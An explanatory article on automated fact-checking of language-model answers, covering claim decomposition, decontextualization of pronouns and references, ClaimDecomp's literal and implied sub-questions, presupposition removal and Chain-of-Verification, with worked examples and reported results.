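# Fact-checking AI answers by breaking them into sub-questions, and the problem of unresolved references

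## How a long answer is checked in parts, and why each part must stand alone

Automated fact-checking of AI answers uses software, usually itself built on a language model, to check what a language model has written against outside sources such as Wikipedia or web search results. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that mixes correct and incorrect statements. A short answer is easy to compare with a source, but a long one, such as a biography or an explanation of a disease, makes many separate statements. The usual procedure, which researchers call decompose-then-verify, is to split the answer into small claims, check each claim separately and combine the verdicts. Its weakness is that sentences often depend on the ones around them for their meaning. If a sentence beginning "She shared it with" is taken out of the answer, a reader can no longer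 tell who "she" is or what "it" refers to.

A single true-or-false verdict on a whole response doesn't show how much of it is right. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, counted 4.4 pieces of information in the average sentence written by ChatGPT, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported information with unsupported. If one error makes a text false, a biography with two thirds of its facts right gets the same mark as one with a tenth right. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had people check 1,913 claims from 170 Japanese responses. The evidence was enough to confirm or refute 1,179 of the claims, and 21% of those were wrong. That is about seven settled claims per response, so if errors fell at random, roughly four in five responses would contain at least one. The models that wrote these responses date from 2023 and 2024,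 and newer ones may err less. The checking cost about $7.50 per claim, which is the main reason to automate it.

### From a response to a score

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) divides the procedure into four steps: decompose, retrieve, verify and aggregate. Most systems include the first step, though researchers dispute whether it makes the verdicts more accurate. A language model receives the response with instructions and a few worked examples, and returns a list of short claims. Many systems ask for atomic claims, each meant to state a single fact, but there is no agreed point at which to stop splitting. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two facts, but Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) point out in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* that it could be split further, even into "California exists". *Molecular Facts*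 (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) cites averages from 20.2 to 32.9 claims per biography, depending on the method.

The system then searches the web or a fixed collection of documents for each claim and takes the top results as evidence. Hu and colleagues used three Wikipedia articles or ten Google results per claim. A verifier, usually another language model, checks whether this evidence entails the claim. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "The bridge opened in May 1932" entails "The bridge opened in 1932", but not the other way round. Metropolitansky and Larson apply the same test to claim extraction, requiring that the response entail every claim extracted from it.

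The last step combines the verdicts into a single yes or no. A system can use the lowest claim score, but then one wrongly low score from the verifier fails the whole text. Hu and colleagues instead use the harmonic mean, an average that gives low scores extra weight. Suppose the verifier scores four claims 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the text fails if the system uses the minimum, 0.3, but passes if it uses the harmonic mean, 0.6.

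The other common result is a proportion. Min and colleagues measure factual precision, the share of a response's claims that the evidence supports:

factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

A response with twelve claims, nine of them supported, has a precision of 9/12, or 75%. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), a paper on the factuality of long answers, still uses this measure, with GPT-5 checking the claims. Every claim counts equally, even though only a quarter of the claims that Niwa and colleagues collected answered the question directly. Precision also doesn't measure what a response leaves out, so a response of one safe sentence can score 100%. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) therefore combines precision with a second number that falls when a response contains too few supported claims for its kind of task.

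### Statements and sub-questions

Some systems split a response into sub-questions. A statement such as "The bridge opened in 1932" includes the answer, so the checker only has to accept or reject it. A yes/no question ("Did the bridge open in 1932?") has the same content as the statement. With an open question, such as "When did the bridge open?", the checker has to find an answer and then compare it with the response. Open questions keep the response's answer hidden from whoever does the research, but they can carry a presupposition, which is something a speaker takes for granted without asserting it. For example, anyone who asks why the bridge collapsed assumes that it did.

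Answering one sub-question may also require the answer to another. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) use the invented claim "The founder of Acme was born in France". In one of the search procedures they tested, the program first looks for the founder, checks the name it gets (Mira) against a quotation from the source, and then searches for where Mira was born. Without that substitution, the second question would refer only to "the founder", and the search engine could not identify which founder was meant.

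### One wording, two uses

The wording of each statement or question affects both the search for evidence and the comparison with what the search finds. Song and colleagues use each claim as the search query, and the verifier then compares the claim with the results. In other systems, including that of Niwa and colleagues, a language model writes the query. Niwa and colleagues asked for enough context to distinguish the target from similarly named people and events, but an earlier step had already filled in the references in their claims. A model that sees only the claim can't restore a name missing from it.

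An unresolved reference can therefore cause errors both in the search for evidence and in the check against it. Gunjal and Durrett give the example "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986". A search for this sentence may bring back pages about any woman who won a medal there that year. The verifier may then mark the claim supported because it is true of one of those women, although the response was about Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer. More generally, according to Metropolitansky and Larson, missing context matters when adding it would reverse whether the evidence supports or contradicts the claim, either by bringing back different evidence or by changing how the same evidence bears on the claim.

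Searching for evidence and judging it can fail separately. Pavlíček and colleagues gave a small open model 293 claims to check, at first against small sets of passages they had chosen for relevance. The search found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. Yet the system answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that the evidence decided, and the verifier had the complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases the verifier itself gave that answer, and in the other 18 a rule that the program applied afterwards discarded the verifier's decision. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when the researchers switched to the full collections, which included about twenty million Wikipedia passages. They did not vary pronouns or names, so these results don't measure the effect of unresolved references. The results do suggest that better search queries alone would leave many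 of the errors uncorrected.

### What breaks when a sentence leaves its text

The antecedent of a word like "she" is the earlier expression that fixes what it stands for, and coreference resolution means deciding which expressions in a text stand for the same thing. Splitting an answer separates expressions, most obviously pronouns, from their antecedents. Song and colleagues found that an earlier system had extracted the claim "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of Lanny Flaherty. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) warn in *DNDSCORE* that claims like "He was a director" can produce false positives, because that is true of many men.

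Definite descriptions ("the study", "the research", "the invention") fail in the same way and are easier to overlook because they read like names. Hu and colleagues inspected cases where a checker judged a whole text correctly but got it wrong after they split it. The errors they found included definite descriptions, pronouns and incomplete names.

A partial name can lead a checker to the wrong person without anyone noticing. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine the claim "Miller has been described as an architect", taken from a sentence that called Stephen Miller the architect of President Trump's immigration policies. A search finds John Miller, who designs buildings. The checker marks the claim as supported, which happens to be right, but bases that verdict on evidence about a different person.

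A relative date such as "eight years later" can be resolved from a date elsewhere in the text, but "next year" depends on the date of writing, which may not appear in the text. Another example from Metropolitansky and Larson, "They will update the policy next year", combines a relative date with a pronoun and a definite description.

When a sentence leaves out words that an earlier sentence supplied, there is nothing in the text to flag. In "Smith resigned in March. Jones did too", a reader who sees only the second sentence can't tell what Jones did. Linguists call this ellipsis, and *Get the gist?* (2023) counts both ellipsis and expressions that refer back to earlier text among the things a rewriter has to resolve.

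### Decontextualization

The repair for all of these is decontextualization: rewriting a sentence so that it makes sense outside its text and keeps its original meaning. The standard definition comes from Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*. Take a sentence *s* and its context *c*, the sentences that precede it. A new sentence *s′* is a valid decontextualization of *s* if

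1. a reader can interpret *s′* with no context at all, and
2. *s′* with no context has the same truth-conditional meaning as *s* has in *c*.

Truth-conditional meaning is what must be the case for a sentence to be true, which excludes anything the speaker only hints at. For example, if you ask whether Croatia has ever won the World Cup and someone replies that its best result was reaching the 2018 final, they are hinting that it has not. The rewritten sentence need not preserve that hint.

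A claim that still contains an unexplained "she" fails condition 1, and any reader can see the fault. If the rewriter replaces "she" with the wrong woman's name, the claim meets condition 1 but fails condition 2, and a reader can find the error only by comparing the claim with the original text.

Choi and colleagues sort the edits into four kinds:

- replacing an unclear expression with a clear one, so that "the copper statue" becomes "The Statue of Liberty" and "Meg" becomes "Megan 'Meg' Griffin";
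- deleting discourse markers such as "for instance" and "therefore", which only make sense after another sentence;
- adding a phrase that the context implies, either to a noun ("all fights in the Ultimate Fighting Championship") or to the whole sentence ("at the 2018 Cannes Film Festival");
- adding background that merely helps the reader, as in "the American rock band The Eagles", which is optional.

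They deliberately left "thus far" unchanged, assuming that the date of writing carries over to the new sentence. This is risky for a fact-checker, who may check the response months after it was written. Niwa and colleagues found that the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time, and they tied every label to a date.

About 60% of the Wikipedia sentences in Choi and colleagues' training data needed small edits to stand alone, 31% already stood alone, and 9% could not be fixed with small edits. People also find this rewriting hard, and when two of the researchers judged a sample of human rewrites, they accepted only 78.5% as sufficiently and correctly decontextualized.

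### A worked example

Suppose a model writes this response:

> Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. She shared it with her husband. Eight years later she won the prize again, this time alone.

A splitter that stays close to the wording gets four claims from the answer. The first stands alone. The second is easy to rewrite as "Marie Curie shared the 1903 physics prize with Pierre Curie", which is true, though Henri Becquerel also had a share. The third, "Eight years later she won the prize again", does not identify the winner, prize or year, so nobody can check it as it stands. "She" is Marie Curie and "eight years later" is 1911, but "the prize" could mean either a Nobel Prize or the physics prize. Curie's 1911 award was the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and she never won the physics prize again, so the claim is true only if "the prize" means a Nobel Prize.

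| Claim | "The prize" = a Nobel Prize | "The prize" = the physics prize |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. | supported | supported |
| She shared it with her husband. | supported | supported |
| Eight years later she won the prize again. | supported | not supported |
| This time she won it alone. | supported | not supported |
| Factual precision | 4/4 = 100% | 2/4 = 50% |

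The misreading makes two claims fail because the fourth depends on the third. A mechanical rewriter may well produce this misreading. The coreference program that Choi and colleagues tested replaces an expression with an earlier, longer expression for the same thing, and the only candidate here is "the Nobel Prize in Physics". A reader who knows Curie's career will prefer the more charitable reading, partly because it makes the claim true, but the check was supposed to find out whether the claim is true. Leaving the references unresolved is no safer, because Song and colleagues count a claim as unsupported if the search results don't settle it. If the searches for the last three claims find nothing usable, the score drops to 1/4.

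### Giving the verifier the whole response

A simpler remedy would be to leave the claims unchanged and give the verifier the full response along with them. Niwa and colleagues tried adding the question and the response for six models and scored the results by macro-F1. An F1 score for each verdict (supported, refuted, or not enough information) balances missed cases against false alarms. Macro-F1 is the average of the three scores, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. A verifier that always answered "supported" would be right on 53% of the study's claims but score only 0.23.

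When the verifier already had the passage that settles the claim, adding the question and response cut the score of LLM-jp-4, an open Japanese model, from 0.741 to 0.370. Its share of "supported" verdicts rose from 54% to 93%, although it was instructed to use the surrounding text only to resolve references. The other three open models did about as badly, while GPT-5.1's score fell by 0.062 and Sonnet 5's by 0.011. The test is somewhat unfair to the idea of adding context, since the claims had already been rewritten and the context had little left to contribute, but it shows that a weaker verifier may treat a response as evidence for the claims taken from it.

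*DecMetrics* (2025) suggests that rewriting claims to stand alone may not matter much, because verifiers can often infer who "he" is, especially when the retrieved pages supply the context, and a mistaken rewrite can make the verdict worse. How often references are left unresolved depends on the splitter. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors read 410 claims that a model had extracted under instructions to make each one self-contained. Only 13 of them (3.2%) needed the surrounding text, but the claims came from just 15 responses, so that is still nearly one per response. The pipeline in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) includes a second pass to catch unresolved pronouns and other common faults. According to *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), a long response usually contains hundreds of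 atomic facts. At a rate of 3.2%, a response with 200 claims would contain about six that can't be checked as written.

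## Sub-questions for political claims: ClaimDecomp and questions that assume too much

Politicians can mislead people with correct figures. In a speech in August 2020, Joe Biden said that violent crime fell 15% when he was vice president and that the murder rate was up 26% that year under Donald Trump. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, found both figures right but rated the statement "half-true", because Biden was comparing different periods and different kinds of crime. A checker that splits the statement into two claims and looks up each one would find nothing wrong with it.

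*Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (Chen, Sriram and colleagues, 2022) introduces ClaimDecomp, a dataset of 1,200 political claims from PolitiFact. It leaves out claims with three or fewer verbs, since a claim about a single statistic rarely implies more than it states. Eight freelancers with experience in literature or politics worked on the dataset, two to each claim. They read the claim and the paragraph in which PolitiFact's journalists justify their rating, then wrote yes/no questions that the paragraph answers, along with the answers. Each person wrote an average of 2.7 questions per claim, for a total of 6,555.

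The questions had to cover the whole claim without repeating each other, and each answer had to affect how much a reader believes the claim. When the researchers compared the two people's questions for 50 claims, 18% had no counterpart in the other person's set. That is good agreement for such an open task, but both people had read the same paragraph, so their agreement may reflect what the journalists asked rather than what checking the claim required.

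### Literal and implied sub-questions

A literal sub-question is one that somebody could ask knowing only the claim. An implied sub-question takes some further knowledge to think of. On Chen and colleagues' poster for the project, Biden's statement has two of each:

- Did the murder rate in 2020 increase by 26% from 2019? (literal)
- Did the crime rate fall by 15% during Biden's vice presidency? (literal)
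- Is Biden comparing crime rates from the same time interval? (implied)
- Are the violent crime rate and the murder rate directly comparable? (implied)

The answers to the literal questions are "yes" and the answers to the implied ones are "no". The claims that Chen and colleagues sorted by hand had about two literal questions and one implied question each. The claims contained 56% of the words in their literal questions but 28% of the words in their implied ones, so a program that only rearranges a claim's wording will miss most of the implied questions.

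About three quarters of the implied questions needed either knowledge of the subject or background to the claim. Others spelled out what the speaker was hinting at. For example, a Facebook post claimed that Nancy Pelosi had put $1.25 million into Tesla shares one day before Biden signed an order making the whole federal fleet electric. The annotator asked whether this was improper insider trading, which the post never states. Decontextualization, as Choi and colleagues define it, would not help here. It preserves what a sentence asserts but may drop what the sentence implies, so a self-contained version of the post could lose the suggestion that PolitiFact objected to.

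### What a model can ask from the claim alone

Chen and colleagues trained T5-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, to write the questions. They told it how many to write. One of the researchers then judged how many of the annotators' 146 questions for 50 claims the model had matched in meaning. In their better set-up, the model wrote all the questions for a claim at once.

| What the model saw | All questions | Literal | Implied |
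|---|---|---|---|
| The claim | 58% | 74% | 18% |
| The claim and PolitiFact's justification | 81% | 95% | 50% |

They judged by hand because automatic measures overrated the similarity between questions. One measure gave a score of 0.99 out of 1 to the pair "Are all students in Georgia required to attend chronically failing schools?" and the same question without "all", though the answers could well differ.

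Giving the model the justification nearly triples the share of implied questions it finds, but nobody has a justification when checking a new claim. As Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, the annotators worked backwards from the evidence. The 18% is therefore low partly because the model hadn't read that evidence. Newer models know far more than T5 and would probably do better, especially where a question needs general knowledge. But any model would probably struggle to tell from a claim alone that a politician's figures are out of date. The score also gives no credit for sensible questions that the annotators didn't think of, such as whether Trump was responsible for the rise in murders.

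### Do the questions help to find evidence?

For this test, Chen and colleagues used PolitiFact's article on each of the 50 claims, about 12 paragraphs long, instead of searching the web. They tested whether a program could pick out the paragraphs that three linguistics students had marked as evidence. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, turned each question into a statement and its negation. A model trained to judge entailment then scored every paragraph against both.

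With the entailment model that worked best, the F1 score was 36.9 for the claim alone, 44.7 with T5's questions and 59.6 with the annotators' questions. Random choice scored 24.9 and people scored about 69. The gain from T5's questions is smaller than it looks, because another entailment model reached 40.9 with the claim alone, and that model did worse with questions of either kind. The annotators' questions also had an unfair advantage, because most came from a paragraph of the same article that the program was searching.

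Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves a circular problem. Good questions make it easier to find evidence, but a model needs some evidence before it can write good questions. They suggest alternating between the two by searching with the claim, writing questions from the results, and searching again.

ClaimDecomp's sub-questions don't have to stand alone, because the reader is supposed to have the claim, the speaker and the date. One annotator wrote, "Did this hiring vendor recruit two agents with this first round of funding?" Such questions probably did little harm in the evidence test, because each article dealt with one claim and "this hiring vendor" could hardly mean anyone else. GPT-3 could not have filled in the name, since it saw only the question. A web search for the question could return pages about any recruitment firm.

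### From "yes" answers to a rating

PolitiFact rates claims on a six-step scale from "pants on fire" to "true". Chen and colleagues tested the simplest way to get from the answers to a rating:

predicted truth = sub-questions answered "yes" ÷ all sub-questions

They divided the range from 0 to 1 into six equal bands. A share below 1/6 means "pants on fire". The next bands are "false", "barely true", "half true", "mostly true" and, from 5/6 upwards, "true". Biden's statement scores 2/4, which falls in the "half true" band and matches PolitiFact's rating.

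In their poster, Chen and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 0.46 for this method, against 0.16 for random guessing. They give the same numbers in their paper but call 0.46 an upper bound. The method reached it only after one of them had removed questions unrelated to the claim, about 0.3 questions per claim. Without that step, it had a macro-F1 of 0.30.

| Method, on 50 claims | Macro-F1 | Rating exactly right | Average error in steps |
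|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "yes" answers | 0.30 | 29% | 1.05 |
| The same, unrelated questions removed by hand | 0.46 | 45% | 0.73 |
| Random guessing | 0.16 | 18% | 1.68 |
| Always the most frequent rating | 0.06 | 23% | 1.31 |

Chen and colleagues write that the method easily beats these baselines, which is true for macro-F1. But counting "yes" answers gives exactly the right rating 29% of the time, compared with 23% for a program that gives every claim the same rating, a difference of three claims out of 50. People who had read the journalists' conclusions supplied the questions and answers in this test. An automatic system would have to write the questions and find the answers itself.

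The method's main fault is that it weights every question equally. Suppose a post says that the mayor, who took office in May, has closed the city's only hospital. The answer is "yes" to whether she is the mayor, whether she took office in May, and whether the city has only one hospital, but "no" to whether she closed it. The share of "yes" answers is 3/4, so the post is rated "mostly true", although the accusation is false. Two more trivial questions with the answer "yes" would raise the share to 5/6 and the rating to "true". The decisive "no" therefore counts for less as the splitter becomes more thorough and adds more questions.

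Chen and colleagues give the example of a claim that the stock market crashed because of Barack Obama's election. Two "yes" and two "no" answers to its sub-questions made it "half true", but PolitiFact had rated it "barely true". Chen and colleagues also found a few questions for which a "yes" counted against the claim.

"Unknown" answers are also a problem, because the formula counts them as "no". The annotator's three questions about the Pelosi post got one "no" and two "unknowns", so the share of "yes" answers is zero and the post is rated "pants on fire", though PolitiFact had found an element of truth in it. Akhter and colleagues found that a wrong verdict on one part of a claim harms the overall verdict more than abstaining does, which is a good reason to keep "unknown" separate from "no".

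The bands are also too narrow for so few questions. With three questions, the share can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the formula can't return "false" or "half true". A "false" rating requires at least four questions, and the claims in this test had 2.9 on average.

Later systems combine the parts differently. *TRUST Agents* (2026) describes a program that joins the parts with a logical formula, so that "The policy reduced unemployment and increased wages in 2024" is true only if every required part holds. *VeriTrail* (2025) likewise requires support for every part before a claim counts as fully supported. Either rule would catch the false story about the mayor. Neither suits implied questions very well, because Biden never asserted that his figures covered the same period. If a checker adds that as a condition, his statement fails, and the checker can no longer distinguish "half true" from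 "false".

A third option is to learn the rating from examples. In the pipeline from *Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild* (2023), a trained classifier takes the claim and a summary of the evidence and picks one of the six ratings. The classifier can in principle learn which faults matter most, but a reader can no longer work out the rating from the answers, which was much of the point of asking separate questions. The pipeline also generated more questions than it needed, some of them redundant, which would distort any simple count.

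### Questions that assume too much

Yes/no questions can still take things for granted. "Were the stock purchases improper insider trading?" presupposes that there were purchases, so a "no" could mean that Pelosi bought the stock legally or that she bought none. Open questions often presuppose more. Chen and colleagues compare their questions with those in an earlier dataset, QABriefs. Its questions about a claim by the singer Taylor Swift about the politician Marsha Blackburn include "Why is Blackburn terrified by Taylor swift?"

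Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025), in *If We May De-Presuppose*, try to remove such assumptions before the check begins. Their example is the claim that a Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928. The first Oscars were awarded in 1929, so the claim is false whatever one thinks of Indian cinema. The method has three steps:

1. A language model writes questions from the claim and the evidence (although the prompt that Roy Dipta and Ferraro print has room only for the claim). Here it asks which Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928.
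2. The model splits each question so that nothing is taken for granted. Was there an Oscar in 1928? If there was, has any Bollywood movie won it? If one has, which?
3. A reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before it answers, receives the claim, the evidence and all the questions. It then decides whether the evidence supports the claim.

The answer to "Was there an Oscar in 1928?" is "no", so the other questions no longer apply and the claim fails. The verdict doesn't depend on the number of "yes" answers, so one decisive "no" can be enough to reject the claim.

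The reasoning model doesn't have to write down an answer to each question. When Roy Dipta and Ferraro added a separate step to answer the questions, accuracy fell in five of six comparisons, and they suspect that wrong answers led to wrong final verdicts. Systems in which a model writes sub-questions about its own draft may have the same problem, since they usually depend on separate answers.

### Where removing presuppositions helped

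Roy Dipta and Ferraro tested the method on 5,073 biomedical claims from the BioNLI dataset and 358 Wikipedia claims from WiCE. All the claims came with evidence, so the tests did not measure search. The reasoning models were o4-mini, which OpenAI released in 2025, and two open models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B. The researchers ran o4-mini on only 300 of the biomedical claims because of its cost. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on the rest.

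They also varied the instructions for the last step. One prompt came from earlier research (MiniCheck), and they wrote the other two (SG1 and SG2) themselves. These are the results for o4-mini, in per cent:

| Claims | Prompt | No questions | Ordinary questions | Presuppositions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioNLI | MiniCheck | 74.3 | 71.8 | 74.7 |
| BioNLI | SG1 | 68.3 | 71.7 | 73.0 |
| BioNLI | SG2 | 70.8 | 71.3 | 74.8 |
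| WiCE | MiniCheck | 84.0 | 84.1 | 84.7 |
| WiCE | SG1 | 79.1 | 83.5 | 83.1 |
| WiCE | SG2 | 79.4 | 83.3 | 82.5 |

Roy Dipta and Ferraro report gains of 2 to 5% over their baselines, but much of that comes from using questions at all. The effect of removing presuppositions is the difference between the last two columns. This effect is largest on the biomedical claims, where o4-mini gained up to 3.5 points, or about ten claims out of 300. The open models gained less there, from 0 to 1.3 points.

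They also write that removing presuppositions "consistently improves performance across all settings", but their own figures contradict this. On WiCE, it lowered the scores of both o4-mini and QwQ-32B by 0.3 to 1.8 points, with both SG1 and SG2. In the full results, it helped in 13 of the 18 combinations of data, model and prompt, made no difference in one and hurt in four. On FEVER, an older set of Wikipedia claims that average eight words, the full method never did better than a model with no questions. Those claims leave little to split, and the models already scored about 95%.

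The paper also finds that asking questions makes a verdict depend less on the prompt's wording. Without questions, o4-mini's scores on WiCE differed by 4.9 points between the best and worst prompts. The gap was 0.8 points with ordinary questions and 2.2 with questions whose presuppositions had been removed. Ordinary questions gave more consistent scores than presupposition-free ones in five of the six pairings of model and dataset. So the stability seems to come from asking questions rather than from removing what they assume.

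One WiCE example suggests why. The claim was that the ice hockey player Rowney made his NHL debut on 31 January 2017, which the evidence supports. Roy Dipta and Ferraro show that, without questions, the model used the document's own date, 1 February, and rejected the claim. When it was also given the question of when Rowney made his debut, it accepted the claim. That question would be enough whether or not a second one asked if he had made a debut at all.

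Roy Dipta and Ferraro did not check by hand whether the rewritten questions were free of presuppositions, and their printed examples show that some still had them. In one example, five questions about a hormone disorder (DM) became twenty. The new list includes "Does DM exist?" but also keeps "What causes the ACTH hypersecretion in DM?", which assumes that the hypersecretion occurs.

The rewriting also produced new unresolved references. One question in the list begins "If such a mutation exists", four places before the question that asks about a mutation. Another begins "If it is expressed in a specific location" and follows a question about something else. The instructions called for questions that make sense out of context, but a question that starts with "if" tends to depend on the one before it. Here the model skipped at least ten of the twenty questions and wrongly rejected the claim.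 One example can't show that the muddled order caused the error, though it probably made the task harder.

### Something that doesn't exist, or someone the checker can't identify

False presuppositions and unresolved pronouns are easy to confuse because both keep a checker from finding what an expression in the question is meant to refer to. In "Which Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928?" the checker knows exactly what to look for, but it may not exist. In "Which prize did she win in 1986?" the woman exists, and the prize may too, but the checker can't tell who she is.

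The two problems also need different fixes. The checker needs outside evidence to find out whether there was an Oscar in 1928, but it can only find out who "she" is from the response itself. A program that adds the question "Did she win a prize in 1986?" removes a presupposition but still can't identify the woman.

False presuppositions and unresolved pronouns also tend to cause different errors. When a question presupposes something false, a search may find nothing, and a cautious verifier will answer "not enough information" when it should refute the claim. A search on a question with an unresolved pronoun is more likely to return good evidence about the wrong person.

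The claim "The study found a 40% reduction" could have either of two faults, or both. The splitter may have dropped a name that the response gave earlier, or the model may have invented the study. Adding the full title and year fixes the first fault, but the study still may not exist. A checker of AI answers therefore has to identify the study before it can check whether the study exists.

### ClaimDecomp's standards in a later system

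Researchers still use ClaimDecomp's rules for writing sub-questions. In *Think Right, Not More*, Chungkham, V and colleagues (2025) check claims that contain numbers, such as the claim that money sent home by Kenyans abroad passed 400 billion shillings in 2021. Their prompt calls for yes/no questions that cover the claim, don't overlap, bear on its truth, and are clear and grammatical, but it doesn't require each question to make sense on its own.

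In their main method, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, reasons about each claim ten times and a second model picks the most convincing attempt. Adding sub-questions lowered macro-F1 from 53.2 to 51.8 out of 100. The drop was largest, at five F1 points, for claims with conflicting evidence. When they instead took the majority verdict of the ten attempts, sub-questions made almost no difference.

Chungkham and colleagues blame questions about side issues, which drew the model away from the point that decided the claim. They also say that ten separate attempts already cover a claim from several sides, so the questions added little. ClaimDecomp's rules forbid irrelevant questions, but a model that has seen only the claim often can't predict which questions will matter.

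Sub-questions also helped train the same system to recognise harder claims. Chungkham and colleagues recorded which training claims the model could judge without sub-questions, and used this record as the training signal. The system now reasons once about an easy claim and ten times about a hard one. This raised macro-F1 slightly, to 53.9, and made the system 1.8 times as efficient.

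## Questions answered without sight of the draft: Chain-of-Verification and Factored Verification

ClaimDecomp's questions test a statement that somebody else made. A language model can also write questions about its own answer, reply to them and correct its first attempt. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe a procedure with four steps:

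1. The model drafts a response.
2. It reads the draft and writes verification questions, which are sub-questions about facts in the draft.
3. It answers the questions.
4. It revises the draft to fit the answers.

Chain-of-Verification gives the example of a draft that lists politicians born in New York, including Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg. When asked where each was born, the model answers Chicago for Clinton and Boston for Bloomberg, which is enough to remove both from the list.

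The model has no search engine, so the method depends on the model being able to state correctly, when asked separately, facts that it got wrong in a longer text. It often could. On lists such as politicians born in a given city, about 17% of the names in the drafts were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly. The two figures measure different things, and the method takes advantage of the fact that it is easier to say where Clinton was born than to think of politicians from a given city. The method asks each question once, unlike methods that repeat a question and treat varying answers as a sign of uncertainty.

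### What the model sees when it answers

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested four versions of the procedure:

- **Joint:** the model writes the questions and answers them in a single prompt, with the draft in view.
- **Two-step:** a second prompt contains all the questions but not the draft.
- **Factored:** each question gets its own prompt, without the draft or the other questions.
- **Factor and revise:** the model answers as in the factored version. A further prompt for each question then shows it the fact from the draft beside the new answer, and the model labels the fact consistent, partially consistent or inconsistent.

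A language model chooses each word based on the text before it. If that text includes a draft that lists Clinton as a New Yorker, the model is more likely to give New York as her birthplace, even if it would have said Chicago without the draft. If it repeats the draft's error, the check finds nothing wrong. A model that can't see the draft may still be mistaken, but the error survives only if the model makes the same mistake again.

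The main experiments used Llama 65B, an open model Meta released in 2023. The table gives the share of names in the lists that belonged on them, and an F1 score for the short factual questions. The biography scores are Min and colleagues' factual precision, computed automatically.

| Task | Draft only | Joint | Two-step | Factored | Factor and revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier lists | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 | not tested |
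| Harder lists | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 | not tested |
| Short questions (F1) | 0.39 | 0.46 | not tested | 0.48 | not tested |
| Biographies | 55.9% | 60.8% | not tested | 63.7% | 71.4% |

Hiding the draft helped on every task, but other steps helped more in the biographies. There, asking questions at all added 4.9 points, hiding the draft added 2.9, and explicitly comparing the answers with the draft at the end added 7.7. The model has to see the draft for that comparison, but by then it has already answered the questions.

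There are too few lists to show whether the two-step or the factored version is better. The 56 easier lists had about one name left on each after revision, so the two-step version's precision of 0.36 is about 21 correct names out of 59, and the factored version's 0.32 is about 21 out of 66. For the harder lists, the two-step version's counts of right and wrong names imply a precision of 0.49, not the printed 0.21, so the paper probably has a misprint there.

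Revision also removes true statements. On the easier lists, the two-step version cut wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per list, but correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. Dhuliawala and colleagues call this "only a relatively small reduction", though it is more than a third. The biographies lost a smaller share of their true statements. Factor and revise cut them from 16.6 facts to 12.3. At the reported precision, supported facts fell from about 9.3 to 8.8, and unsupported ones from about 7.3 to 3.5.

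A yes/no question can carry the draft's answer into a separate prompt. When Dhuliawala and colleagues asked ChatGPT when Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, was born, it correctly answered 29 July 1957. When they asked whether he was born on 27 July 1957, it answered yes. On the harder lists, the factored version had a precision of 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes/no questions. The joint version scored 0.15 with both kinds, perhaps because the draft's answer was already in the model's context.

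An open question avoids this problem, but it has to be about the same fact as the draft. Dhuliawala and colleagues illustrate the comparison step with a draft that mentions "the 1845 U.S. annexation of Texas". The question is when Texas seceded from Mexico, and the answer is 1836. They write that the model should detect an inconsistency, but both dates are right, because Texas was independent for the nine years in between. A model that followed this example would delete a true statement because the question was about a different event.

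### Why "When was he born?" has no answer

In the factored version, the model receives a few worked examples and one question. The draft is left out so that the model can't copy it. But if the question is "When was he born?", the model can't tell who "he" is, because the antecedent is in the draft.

Suppose a draft about Marie Curie says that she shared the 1903 physics prize with her husband and that he was born in 1859. The model plans two questions, "With whom did Marie Curie share the 1903 physics prize?" and "When was he born?" In the joint version, the model can see from the draft that "he" is Pierre Curie. In the two-step version, it has only the first question to go by, and a good answer to that names both Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel, so "he" could be either man. In the factored version, it sees the second question alone and can't tell who "he" is.

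A model does little harm by admitting it can't answer, but one that guesses may pick Becquerel and answer 1852. The comparison step then labels the draft's date, 1859, inconsistent and removes it, even though it was correct. The published prompt has three labels, none of them for a question that can't be answered.

Dhuliawala and colleagues did not count how many questions had unresolved references, but their tasks probably produced few. The questions about lists each contain a name from the list. For the biographies, the model wrote its questions from one passage at a time, usually a sentence, together with the original request, which included the subject's name. It could replace "she" with that name, but it could not restore the name of a film or university named only in an earlier passage. The printed template contains no instruction to write self-contained questions, so the model had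 to learn this from the worked examples.

People who check claims by hand need the same information. Annotators of *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of real-world claims with evidence from the web, must replace "we" with "Nigeria" in the claim "We have 21 million unemployed young men and women", because the speaker was running for president there. Their guide also includes a claim that Israel "already had" half its population vaccinated. They can leave that wording unchanged because the date is stored with the claim, but a separate prompt containing only the question would also leave out the date.

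### Factored Verification

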